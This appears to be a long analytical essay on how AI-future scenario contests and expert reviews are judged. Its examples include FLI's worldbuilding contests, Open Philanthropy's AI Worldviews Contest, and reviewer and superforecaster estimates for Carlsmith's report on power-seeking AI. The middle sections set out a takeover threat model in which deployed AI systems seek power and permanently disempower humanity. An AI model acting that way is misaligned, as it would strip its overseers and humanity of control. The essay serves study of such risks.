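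In the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Yelizarova, one of the organisers, said that the judges would take a month to pick 20 finalists. The public would then have a month to comment, and the judges would use those comments to rank the finalists.

A month is a short time to read 144 entries whose stories and answers alone could run to 5,750 words each, or about 830,000 words in total. The judges probably divided the entries between them or relied on other people to screen them. Whoever did the first reading eliminated 124 entries, so their idea of what was plausible may have mattered more than any decision in the final ranking.

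The public comments are also hard to interpret, because feedback gathered through finalists' own appeals partly measures which finalists have an audience. In *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, Wagner asked readers of an online forum to send the institute feedback and recommended several worlds, including his own. He was open about being a finalist, and the institute wanted as many comments as it could get.

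Some of the people best qualified to judge the FLI contest entered it instead. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) describes the second-prize entry, by researchers from two Cambridge centres, one studying existential risk and the other the future of intelligence. Few people study these subjects full-time, so an organiser who lets them compete has fewer left to put on the panel.

### Could any entry be plausible?

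Soon after the launch, a commenter on the institute's post objected that the ground rules contradicted one another. The commenter expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and with it a technological singularity, meaning progress so fast that nobody can foresee what comes after it. On this view, AI could not still be transforming the world one sector at a time five years after AGI, so no entry that followed the rules could be plausible. Others thought a steady balance of power was unlikely even if AI improved more slowly.

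Anthony Aguirre, who had helped write the rules, replied in the comments on the Future of Life Institute's post. He said the scenario was meant to be interesting, because it had AGI, but "not too interesting". The institute had conservatively kept much of the rest of the world as it was, "varying one thing at a time", and did not claim that the result was the most probable future. He added that a rapid takeoff was not guaranteed. Forecasters on Metaculus put the probability of a transition lasting more than 60 months at about 20%.

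The 20% forecast is a fair answer to the claim that the rules are impossible if one trusts the forecasters, which another commenter did not. It is also a low starting point. If the great powers stayed in balance and avoided a major war in half of those slow transitions, the ground rules would describe about 10% of the futures that contain AGI, before any team added details.

In the contest, "varying one thing at a time" is a mistake because the other things depend on the one that varies. The balance between the United States, the European Union and China depends on their industries, armies and skilled workers, and AGI would change all three. Lucas found a similar mistake in economists' policy models. The method is good practice in a laboratory, where the experimenter can hold the other things constant.

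Aguirre said in the podcast that there was "a little bit of tension" between the power of AGI and a world so much like today's, and that resolving it was part of the entrants' job. Each team therefore has to come up with the treaties or institutions that kept the peace. This leaves the judges with a hard question about international security, and nothing in the published material indicates who on the panel could answer it.

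One commenter thought that the contradiction depended on what counts as AGI. Suppose growth speeds up gradually, so that the world economy doubles over eight years before it doubles in two. An eight-year doubling means average growth of about 9% a year. If growth reaches 9% halfway through, four years of that doubling remain, and the two-year doubling takes another two. If the AI at the 9% stage counts as AGI, the singularity is at least six years away, and a story set five years after AGI fits the rules.

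One problem with this is that Yelizarova had defined AGI in the podcast as AI at least as good as a human at every task. With machines like that, growth of only 9% would need some explanation, such as the bottlenecks Caplan expects in Hanson's em economy. Another commenter objected that even the slow version would seriously disrupt world politics, so the definition can make the rule about AI plausible but not the rule about the great powers.

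The institute had settled much of the plausibility question before any judge read an entry. Every world in the contest has a stable balance of power, so a judge who believes that AGI would upset that balance within a year can't mark a world down for it. She can only judge how well the team has explained how the balance lasted, and could honestly give first prize to a world that she thinks has no chance of coming about.

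At least one prize-winner seems to have thought his own team's scenario was unlikely. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine a World*, a podcast series about the contest, a member of a third-place team said that AGI would probably progress much more slowly than in his story. He called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to develop that fast and for people to handle it well enough to have a real chance of survival. The institute had told entrants that worldbuilding is not prediction, so the prize doesn't show that anyone, including the winner, expected such a world.

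Within the rules, the judges accepted very different futures. Wagner compares one finalist to a United Nations report. In another, a superintelligent AI designs a fungus that lives inside people and makes them healthier and more intelligent. Without separate scores for plausibility and imagination, nobody outside the panel can tell whether the judges thought both worlds were plausible or accepted the second for its imagination despite finding it implausible.

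A different criticism in the same discussion is more useful for designing a panel. The commenter feared that entrants would reach a good future by assuming convenient values for things nobody controls, such as how hard it is to make AI safe. The commenter compared this to people in January 2020 writing hopeful stories about the coming pandemic, in which the virus is a little less infectious, the masks work a little better and the public is a little more obedient. Governments that planned from these stories would adopt bad policies. Difficult actions are fine in such a story, because people can at least attempt them.

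The commenter proposed that judges should grade harshly any world that was "playing on easy mode". Domain experts could do some of this. For example, a machine-learning researcher can tell whether an author has assumed away a known problem in AI safety, even without being able to say whether the world described will exist in 2045. An organiser agreed that good outcomes were more interesting when they came from effort rather than luck, and said the Future of Life Institute would consider adjusting the rules. According to another reply in the institute's comment thread, later contests would use other sets of constraints.

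Wagner applied the test to his own story and admitted that it made the adoption of prediction markets and other new institutions look effortless, when he considered it a long shot. He was more surprised by how gloomy many of the other entries were about big companies and the climate, and by how few of their writers seemed to know that AGI might be difficult to control.

### Nine judges and a persuasive purpose

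The Future of Life Institute published much more about the judging of its next big contest, for creative works on the dangers of superintelligence. *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024) introduces nine judges with biographies and lists three criteria. More than 180 works competed, and 13 received prizes or honourable mentions. Two judges comment on each of the 13, but there are no scores.

The institute called the nine panelists "leaders in the science and communication of AI risks", though communication was better represented than science. The panel included the institute's own communications director, a brand strategist, and a consultant who had led media strategy for the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen. Others worked on AI ethics or governance, and one headed compliance for Google's hardware division. None of the biographies mentions a career in economics, history or machine-learning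 research.

This was a reasonable panel for the contest's purpose. The most important criterion was how effectively a work conveyed the risks of superintelligence to its audience, followed by scientific accuracy and plausibility, then accessibility. The institute explained that an unrealistic work was unlikely to motivate people to take the issue seriously. For that purpose, a judge needs to know whether an audience will believe a scenario, which is a separate question from whether it could happen. A brand strategist may know what an audience will believe better than an economist does.

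The published comments on plausibility are short. One judge thought most of the information in a graphic novel, set in 2052 on a spaceship returning from Mars, was "not far off from what could be possible". Another wrote that the same work "seemed plausible to me". Neither said which parts she had checked or how. Many of the other comments are about length, humour, artwork and production quality.

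One judge, Justin Liang, the compliance head at Google, did make a specific criticism. He reviewed a video game in which the player runs an AI company and tries to benefit humanity. Nearly every technological advance in the game seemed to him to make society worse off, and he couldn't work out why. Reviewers of the 2050 scenario might make similar complaints about cause and effect, such as how growth leads to dividends. A complaint like this gives the designers a specific connection to explain or change, which a comment like "plausible to me" does not.

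As in 2022, the organisers had answered a large question in advance. They asked artists how superintelligence might threaten humanity, and asserted in the brief that people who create agents more capable than themselves in every way should expect to lose control by default. An artist who thought superintelligence would probably be harmless could hardly do well on the main criterion. Two years earlier, the same institute had asked for a bright future with AGI. The winners of the two contests therefore reflect what the organisers requested, and do not show which future the judges considered more likely.

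### Staff, novelists and guest lecturers

Existential Hope, a Foresight Institute programme that encourages hopeful thinking about technology, has run its own worldbuilding challenges. Cities of Orare won first place in 2024. It is set in 2045, and Existential Hope describes it as a world where AI-powered prediction markets improve democracy and policy, first in Africa and then elsewhere. The judges and criteria for that year are hard to trace.

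For 2026, Existential Hope's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* lists four criteria: imagination, ambition grounded in reality, coherence and hopefulness. Coherence means that a world's technology, society, daily life and conflicts fit together reasonably, which is close to internal consistency. Ambition grounded in reality means that a reader could trace a path from today to that world. These two criteria are clearer instructions than a request for plausibility alone, because a judge can assess whether a world makes sense separately from whether the path to it is believable.

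The programme's own staff reviewed the entries. Some well-qualified outsiders gave guest lectures in a free course of about 90 minutes, which every entrant had to complete. They included the economist Anton Korinek on jobs, Robert Lempert on preparing for unknown futures, and the historian and novelist Ada Palmer on storytelling. As judges, they might have caught mistakes that the staff would miss. But asking them to lecture was surely easier, since one recording serves every entrant, while a judge has to read every world. Teaching may also do more good if it removes errors before anyone submits them.

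The same programme did find outside judges for a smaller task. The Foresight Institute's *Launching the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize* offers the prize for the best meme with a scientifically grounded, positive vision of the future. Authorlink's *10k prize for a meme* names judges from the Future of Life Institute, the progress-studies organisation Roots of Progress and elsewhere. Such a panel is easier to assemble, perhaps because it can look at hundreds of memes in an afternoon.

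In late 2025, Aguirre helped judge a contest about his own essay, *Keep the Future Human*, which argues against building AGI and superintelligence. The *Creative Contest* offered more than $100,000 for works that would spread the essay's ideas. One of its suggestions was a story told from 2050 about how humanity came to flourish. Aguirre and colleagues at the institute assessed how well each work engaged with the essay, how well it was executed, and how easily people could enjoy it, but plausibility was not a criterion. An author can judge well whether someone has understood his essay, but he is unlikely to reward a story in which his proposal fails.

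Novelists judge the Protopian Prize, a fiction contest that began in 2026 and has a category for public AI. Schroeder (2026), in *Forget Saving the World. Tell Us What 'Better' Looks Like*, lists Annalee Newitz, Hannu Rajaniemi and himself among the judges. Novelists have spent years making invented societies coherent and believable, and hearing from readers who noticed when the parts didn't fit together. This gives them a relevant skill that academics often lack, but no feedback on whether such a society would work.

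This contest also came with a theory of history. The Protopian Prize's *Write the story of humanity's future* (2026) defines a protopian future as one of continuous, incremental progress, without revolutionary leaps, and asks for "plausible progress". MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario, a century of technological progress in less than a decade, would be hard to fit into that definition. A writer convinced by their argument would have to leave the scenario out to have a good chance of winning, even if the judges found it plausible.

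### Prizes for changing the judges' minds

Two funders offered prizes for arguments about AGI instead of descriptions of a world. The first was the Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders financed. In September 2022 its staff published their probabilities for when AGI would arrive and whether it would lead to catastrophe, and offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that changed their views enough.

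The fund's staff would decide whether their own minds had changed, which was an obvious weakness. They might be too stubborn to admit that a good argument had refuted them, or too fond of arguments from people they knew. So they added a second panel. According to the EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize*, work could also qualify if superforecasters chosen by Good Judgment Inc, a forecasting company, found it informative. These judges had no earlier grants to defend, and if an essay impressed both panels, its success would be harder to attribute to the habits of either.

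The fund and its contest ended in November 2022, when FTX went bankrupt and the fund's staff resigned. The contest could have provided a rare comparison between two very different panels reading some of the same essays about AGI. In a separate exercise, superforecasters reviewed a long report on AI risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

In 2023, Open Philanthropy, a larger funder now called Coefficient Giving, held its AI Worldviews Contest, which drew 135 entries. The funder asked how likely AGI was by 2043, and how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control was if AGI arrived by 2070. The judges were all its own staff, and they rewarded essays that informed their thinking, either by changing their probability estimates or by clarifying the source of a disagreement.

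The funder kept the judges' names private so that entrants would not tailor their entries to one judge's beliefs. It did publish the range of the judges' initial probabilities, which ran from about 10% to about 45% for AGI by 2043 and from about 5% to about 50% for catastrophe. These ranges are more useful to an entrant than a list of job titles, and few other contests have published anything like them.

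A judge can also report a change of mind more easily than a degree of plausibility, because she can compare her probability before and after reading. But the size of the change depends on where she began. If an essay makes an excellent case that the probability of AGI by 2043 is 12%, a judge who started at 45% may move a long way and want to give it first prize, while a judge who started at 10% may barely move, even though the essay is just as good and just as accurate in both cases.

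When Open Philanthropy announced the winners, it said it could easily imagine a different panel reasonably choosing different ones. It also warned that its judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning essays. They had sometimes liked a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected.

Someone asked for a broader panel. Outsiders would have brought other starting points, and an argument the staff had heard many times might have been new to an economist or a historian. But Open Philanthropy was deciding how to spend its own money on AI, so it made sense to find out which arguments moved the people who would advise on the spending. For a reader who wants to know which essays are correct, more judges would help only if they had some way to find out.

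## Invited reviews of long reports and published scenarios

Invited reviewers usually get one long document and a list of questions, whereas contest judges read many entries and leave a sentence or two about each. Outsiders can therefore examine the reasons behind an invited reviewer's verdict. The most useful example is the report on AI risk that Joe Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, because he published most of his reviewers' probabilities along with their comments.

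### Six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examines one way that humanity could permanently lose control of its future by 2070. The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. It also makes and carries out plans, and understands fairly accurately what would follow from gaining power over people. It doesn't have to be good at nearly everything, so the bar is lower than for AGI.

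He gives each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true:

1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than about $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
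5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future: 95%.

Multiplying them gives

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

Carlsmith asks readers to treat his 5% estimate as very tentative. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. Low and high values for each premise gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also had a general doubt about the story, which felt to him like "a very specific way things could go". In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

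No single discipline covers all the premises. Machine-learning researchers are best suited to judge premises 1 and 3, and economists know something about premise 2. Premises 4 and 5 depend heavily on how companies and governments respond to accidents, which historians and political scientists study. Premise 6 is mostly a question of moral philosophy.

### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy recruited the reviewers and sent them the draft with a questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*. The questionnaire asks whether the report is clear, reasonable and convincing. It also requests rough probabilities for claims it describes as imprecise, on the grounds that even rough numbers are better than words like "plausible". Reviewers knew the author would see their answers by default, but they could send private remarks to his colleague.

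*Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists twelve reviewers and links to their comments, often with Carlsmith's replies. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in this form. Among the reviewers whose comments were published, the closest to an economist was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had studied economics and described himself as less steeped in the AI debate. None of the named reviewers is a historian.

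The table gives their probabilities in per cent. The last column is each reviewer's overall estimate, which doesn't always equal the product of the other six.

| Reviewer | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. Major damage | 5. Humans lose power | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, the author | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Ben Levinstein, philosopher | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
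| Christian Tarsney, philosopher | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| David Thorstad, philosopher | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| David Wallace, philosopher | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none given | 2 |
| Neel Nanda, machine-learning researcher | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Anonymous software engineer on an AI research team | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Anonymous academic computer scientist | over 99 | 50 | none given | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | under 0.001 |
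| Nate Soares, AI alignment researcher | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | over 77 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI forecasting researcher | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland, forecaster | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Ben Garfinkel, AI governance researcher | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, economics background | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |

The median overall estimate is about 3%, close to Carlsmith's own, but it is a poor summary of the group because the highest estimate is nearly four million times the lowest. Without the two lowest estimates, from Thorstad and the computer scientist, the highest is still about 190 times the lowest.

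Thorstad's and Kokotajlo's estimates show where such gaps come from. The two reviewers give similar probabilities that APS systems will be feasible (75% and 77%), and both give 98% to the last premise. But Kokotajlo's probability that alignment will be difficult is 750 times Thorstad's, and his probability that humans will lose power is 190 times Thorstad's. Thorstad wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to gain power, and he doubted that any loss of power would be permanent.

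### Discipline, prior views and wording

Four philosophers gave 12%, 3.5%, 2% and 0.00002%, so sharing a discipline didn't lead them to agree. A reviewer's field may have had some influence on the more technical premises. On feasibility, the three reviewers with technical jobs gave 65%, 90% and over 99%, while the philosophers ranged from 10% to 75%. The two technical reviewers who put a number on the difficulty of alignment gave 70% and 80%, higher than any philosopher. But on whether humans would lose power, the three technical reviewers gave 64%, 90% and far below 1%. This fits the idea that technical knowledge helps with claims about machines but not with claims about society, though three people are far too few to establish it.

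Prior views seem to predict the highest estimates in the table better. These came from Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland, who all spent much of their time working on dangerous AI or forecasting it. People may take up such work because they are worried, or become worried because of what they learn there, and the table doesn't show which. Garfinkel is an exception. He also worked on AI risk and knew the arguments well, but his estimate was 0.4%. Carlsmith acknowledged in the report that he and most of the people he discussed the subject with belonged to a group heavily selected for concern about it.

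The reviewers also saw Carlsmith's numbers before giving their own. Four of the twelve gave exactly his 80% for incentives, and Aschenbrenner repeated Carlsmith's figures for premises 2, 3 and 4. They may have agreed with him, but people who have just read a number also tend to give one close to it. An organiser could reduce this effect by collecting reviewers' probabilities before showing them the author's.

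Unclear wording made the report harder to assess, and more expertise would not have fixed that. Garfinkel found the report much clearer than nearly all other writing on the subject, but he struggled to put a probability on its central claim because he wasn't sure which outcomes counted as permanent disempowerment. He asked whether the world of emulated people in Hanson's *The Age of Em* would count. Carlsmith answered that it depended on whether those people were human and on how far humans had intended to hand over power. He considered it an edge case if humans lost power through a long series of voluntary trades that most of them would have regretted on reflection.

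That is a large ambiguity for a reviewer of a post-AGI scenario. Two economists could both expect humans to end up as comfortable pensioners in an economy run by machines. One might count this as disempowerment and give premise 5 a high probability, while the other gives it a low one. Readers could then think the two expect different futures, when they only define "disempowerment" differently.

Other reviewers had similar problems. Carlsmith suspected that the computer scientist had misread the last premise, which would explain an answer far below 0.1%. Soares used his own broader idea of worrying AI systems instead of Carlsmith's definition. He expected this to do little harm but admitted that it might explain some of the apparent disagreement.

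### Arguments a number can't carry

The comments are often more informative than the probabilities. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, argued that competition already keeps powerful agents with bad aims in check. His examples were China, which has a huge population and a strong military, and Amazon, which has great power but mostly serves other people's goals. He expected a dangerous AI system to appear in a world full of other advanced AI, including systems that rival states built to fight each other. He therefore thought a catastrophe would require either very sudden progress by one system or a long deception in which many systems failed in the same way.

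Carlsmith replied that competition among AI systems wouldn't necessarily help humans. No single human rules the world, and people check each other's power, but chimpanzees still have no say in what happens to them. He imagined powerful AI systems that each try to increase the clicks on a different website. They might hold one another in check forever, while humans can no longer compete with any of them.

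Aschenbrenner's evidence shows that competition has restrained firms and states in societies where the competitors were run by people and needed people. Whether competition would protect humans after AGI depends on whether humans, with whatever machines they still control, remain competitors. An economist can identify that condition, but Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner disagree about whether it will hold, and neither can check that now.

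Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about warning shots, early AI accidents serious enough to frighten people but small enough to survive. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Soares expected civilisation to squander them. He argued that governments had failed to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though its benefits were dubious and only a few academics defended it. AI would have enormous business interests behind it. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong public reactions to the much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

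Both men were choosing precedents from the history of technology, and neither was a historian. A historian could have asked them why reactors provoked a stronger response than virus research did, and whether those reasons would apply to software that millions of people already depended on. She still couldn't have told them which precedent AI would follow.

Carlsmith thanks two of these reviewers, Garfinkel and Soares, for their input on earlier versions. Garfinkel wrote that he would have changed his mind more if he hadn't already known many of the points from drafts and conversations. According to the questionnaire, the answers would also help improve the next version. The reviews were therefore partly help with the writing and partly an assessment of the report, and readers can distinguish the two only because the comments are public.

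### Twenty-one superforecasters

A second group, 21 superforecasters recruited by Good Judgment, reviewed the report after its publication. The Future Fund had started the project, and Open Philanthropy later supported it with a $231,000 contract. That is about $11,000 per forecaster, although the money also covered Good Judgment's work and extra questions about AGI. Few contest organisers could pay that much to have one document reviewed.

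The forecasters answered nearly the same questionnaire. They first worked alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform where they could challenge one another and revise. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, reports the medians of their final forecasts, from May 2023:

| Premise | Carlsmith's original estimate | Superforecasters' median |
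|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humans lose power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would want and build these systems and find them hard to align. They differed from him about what would happen next, and their estimates fit a future in which dangerous systems exist but people usually prevent or contain the damage. Much of the disagreement is therefore about institutions, and generalists may be as qualified to judge it as AI researchers.

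Carlsmith thought the last premise was largely a matter of ethics, which gave him less reason to defer to forecasters on it. This doesn't explain most of the gap. Multiplying the probabilities of only the first five premises gives a 5.4% chance of humans losing power with his original figures and about 0.5% with the forecasters' medians, a tenfold difference.

This group also had trouble with definitions. One superforecaster with expertise in AI gave two sets of answers for two readings of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them. Another superforecaster's data listed 0.01% on several questions where the written review seemed to give a different answer, such as "less than 0.5%", or no answer, so Carlsmith corrected the entries. The group also put the probability of APS systems by 2070 at 80% but of AGI by 2070 at only 40%. The definitions differ, so both estimates could be right,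 but Carlsmith wondered whether they differ enough to justify such a gap.

In answer to the additional questions, the forecasters gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, if AGI arrived by 2070. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, which implies about a 2.4% chance of both. This is higher than their 1% for Carlsmith's scenario, but it covers another 130 years and doesn't require his six steps.

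Carlsmith did not move far towards their view. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to trust their numbers on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already allowed for many thoughtful people worrying less than he did. But he recognised that higher numbers from them would have made him more confident, so to be consistent, he had to become at least somewhat less confident when they gave lower ones.

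He also saw a problem with judging superforecasters by their arguments. They may know the same considerations as everyone else but be better at weighing them, and a written review would hardly show that skill. An author who changes his mind only when he reads a new argument would then miss most of what superforecasters have to offer. But if their skill doesn't extend to the 2060s, such an author would be right to ignore their bare numbers.

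### Whether multiplication lowers the answer

Soares's main objection to Carlsmith's method was that if an author breaks a claim into $n$ steps and gives each about 50% because that seems reasonably cautious, the result will be close to $1/2^n$, whatever the subject. Six steps give about 1.6%, and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of steps. People interested in forecasting call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

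The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, but people get wrong answers from it when they don't fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose governments are equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI, and each of two safety failures has a 10% chance under competent governments and a 90% chance under incompetent ones. A reviewer who doesn't know which kind of government there will be should give the first failure 50%. Once it has happened, she should strongly suspect incompetence, which raises the chance of the second failure to 82% and makes the probability of both 41%. If she gives the second failure 50% as well, she gets only 25%, and over six premises the error can become much larger.

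Soares tested the method on himself. The three-premise version in Carlsmith's appendix gave him 77%, while quick answers to the six-premise version gave 69%. He thought both were too low.

He also suggested reversing the argument. Perhaps humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and the research community is competent and takes alignment seriously. Someone who cautiously gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at just 22.5%. The numbers were illustrative, but the example shows that an author can make either outcome look unlikely by listing everything it requires.

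Lifland had a related complaint that the report's focus on how a catastrophe might happen draws attention to whether some particular system would seize power. He wanted to start from a safe state of the world and ask how likely humanity was to reach it, since safety requires that nobody deploys a dangerous system. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of deploying one, the chance that at least one would do so would be 65%. He thought reviewers found it hard to account for the number of developers, and also avoided very high probabilities because such numbers seemed overconfident.

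In the report, Carlsmith had warned about several of these biases, which is why he included the shorter version in the appendix. Its probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% also multiply to about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check, since he had grown used to the six premises by the time he wrote it.

Carlsmith replied to Soares that some claims do require many things to happen. For instance, anyone who predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you should multiply the probabilities of those events. In his view, a good breakdown has a premise for each separate uncertainty in the claim, and if a hidden factor links several premises, the author should make that factor a premise too. He thought his own argument needed at least three steps. Soares's list of three conditions for survival worked only if humanity needed all of them, and Carlsmith saw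 some chance of surviving without them. He told Lifland that a full account of safe outcomes would require him to estimate many other things outside the report, including human misuse of AI.

Still, judging by several reviewers' estimates, breaking up the question seems to have mattered. In the discussion under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Garfinkel wrote that the probabilities he gave the premises multiplied to 0.4%, though he would have predicted something closer to a couple of per cent. Carlsmith said he was sympathetic to the idea of a downward bias. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, partly because he shared Soares's worry.

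The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate of 1%, but this is weaker evidence, because the product of medians needn't equal the median of the products. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 100% and 10%, another gives them 10% and 100%, and a third gives both 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying the medians gives 1%. But two of the three forecasters put the overall probability at 10%, so the median overall probability is 10%.

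None of this shows whether the lower or the higher numbers are closer to the truth. Someone who gives 2% when asked directly and 0.4% when asked in steps has contradicted herself and needs to think again. She may decide that her direct answer was careless. An organiser can detect such contradictions with little extra effort by asking for both answers.

### Economists and explosive growth

Open Philanthropy had also asked economists to review a report closer to their subject. Tom Davidson's 2021 report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* considers whether world output might grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. At that rate, output would double about every 2.6 years.

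Davidson relies on standard theories in which new ideas raise output. For much of history, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, so growth could speed up. This loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI could do the work of researchers and other workers, higher output could pay for more machines, and the loop could start again without more births.

Economists are well trained to check whether this conclusion follows from the theories. They can also identify what would stop such growth. Suppose people now spend 10% of their working time on tasks that no machine can do, and the economy needs every task in fixed proportions. Even if machines did everything else at no cost, output could grow at most tenfold once everyone had moved to the remaining tasks. At 30% a year, output would reach that limit in about nine years, after which further growth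 would have to come from another source.

So the forecast depends heavily on whether any essential tasks remain for humans, and on how easily the economy can do without them. Growth economists have good reasons to ask about such bottlenecks, but their data come from economies where people did nearly all the thinking. An economist might reject 30% growth because total output in the United States has grown at roughly 3% a year over the past century, which is an argument from the historical record. But she might also reject it because she expects one bottleneck to persist. That is a claim about AI, and a machine-learning researcher may be able to correct it. She needs to make clear in her review which argument she is making.

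Carlsmith treated economists' opinions as evidence even without knowing their reasons. He noted in 2023 that academic economists and investors in financial markets seemed to consider extreme AI-driven growth less likely than he did, and this made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view.

### Advice on the scenarios of 2025

Scenario writers usually consult people before publication, when the story is still easy to change. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, follows an AI company and its rivals until AI systems take over AI research and then much else. *AI 2027* reports feedback from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants played governments, companies and AI systems. The exercises gave the writers ideas about how such actors might respond to each other. They didn't independently assess the finished scenario,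 and people who play a crisis from the writers' starting point have already accepted much of the scenario.

In December 2025 the authors published a new model of AI timelines, which put the full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier model had. Anyone who had approved the story's dates now disagreed with the authors, though advisers who had approved of its politics had no reason to change their minds.

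The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published more detail about how it consulted people. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios, which differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and how few organisations control the best systems. In one, progress plateaus. In the other four, a few companies dominate, governments negotiate limits, the United States and China race each other, or AI rapidly improves itself. Each scenario has more than one ending.

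To build its scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations listed 25 factors that might affect important decisions and kept nine. These included whether AI could automate AI research, whether anyone knew how to align very capable systems, and whether countries had signed a binding safety agreement. Each factor could be true or false, which gives $2^9 = 512$ combinations. Staff examined pairs and triplets of factors, discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories.

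Reviewers could usefully challenge many of the judgements behind these eliminations. The staff ruled out a major US–China race without automated AI research because they thought governments would not otherwise treat AI as a high enough priority. A security analyst might reply that states have raced over weapons with much less to gain. The staff also left out the case in which powerful models are freely downloadable but nobody misuses them on a large scale. They thought this could happen but was less relevant to policy, so its absence doesn't mean they found it implausible.

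One combination of factors, a narrow American lead over China and a single developer a year ahead of everyone else, is ruled out using inconsistent definitions. The list of factors defines a narrow American lead as less than a year, but the explanation for ruling out the combination defines it as at least a year. The two factors conflict under the first definition if the leading developer is American, but they are compatible under the second.

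The centre then invited about 20 people from academia, civil society and government, excluding anyone with a direct industry affiliation. The participants commented on drafts, joined discussions and answered questions about their own specialities, such as biosecurity or Chinese AI. The centre borrowed elements of the Delphi method, in which experts give their views in several rounds and can revise them after seeing what others think.

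The advice changed at least one scenario substantially. The staff had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to open conflict. Some advisers thought a long standoff between cautious powers was also possible, so the final version includes both endings. This improved the scenarios, but as a result readers can no longer tell from the published text who objected to what. The list of advisers includes Kokotajlo, whose median date for APS systems was 2030 when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. The list does not indicate whether he found the plateau scenario plausible, and the centre chose not to assign probabilities to any of the scenarios.

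Most of the advisers work on AI policy or forecasting, which suits scenarios about how AI develops. None of the nine factors is mainly about wages, household wealth or taxation. The centre considered including a rise in unemployment but dropped it because it saw unemployment as a consequence of other factors. Scenarios of how people live after AGI would have needed different factors and probably different advisers.

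The same few people also appear repeatedly. Kokotajlo and Lifland reviewed Carlsmith's report, wrote *AI 2027* and, like Davidson, advised the Centre for Future Generations. The centre usually capped its own projections of computing power at those in *AI 2027*. If the centre's scenarios and *AI 2027* describe similar growth in computing power, a reader who treats them as independent is counting one estimate twice.

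## How much reviewers agree when agreement is measured

No organiser of an AI scenario contest seems to have published a measure of how much its judges agreed. The Future of Life Institute lists every ground rule of its 2022 contest but gives no agreement figure. Carlsmith's reviewers published their numbers, which vary enormously, but these cover only one report, and measuring agreement takes several items. If three judges all give one scenario 7 out of 10, they may agree about it, or they may give every scenario a 7.

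The closest cases in which agreement has been measured come from science, where two or more experts often judge the same paper or grant proposal. These are only comparisons, but grant reviewers, like scenario reviewers, judge something that hasn't happened yet, in their case the proposed research.

### Two committees, the same papers

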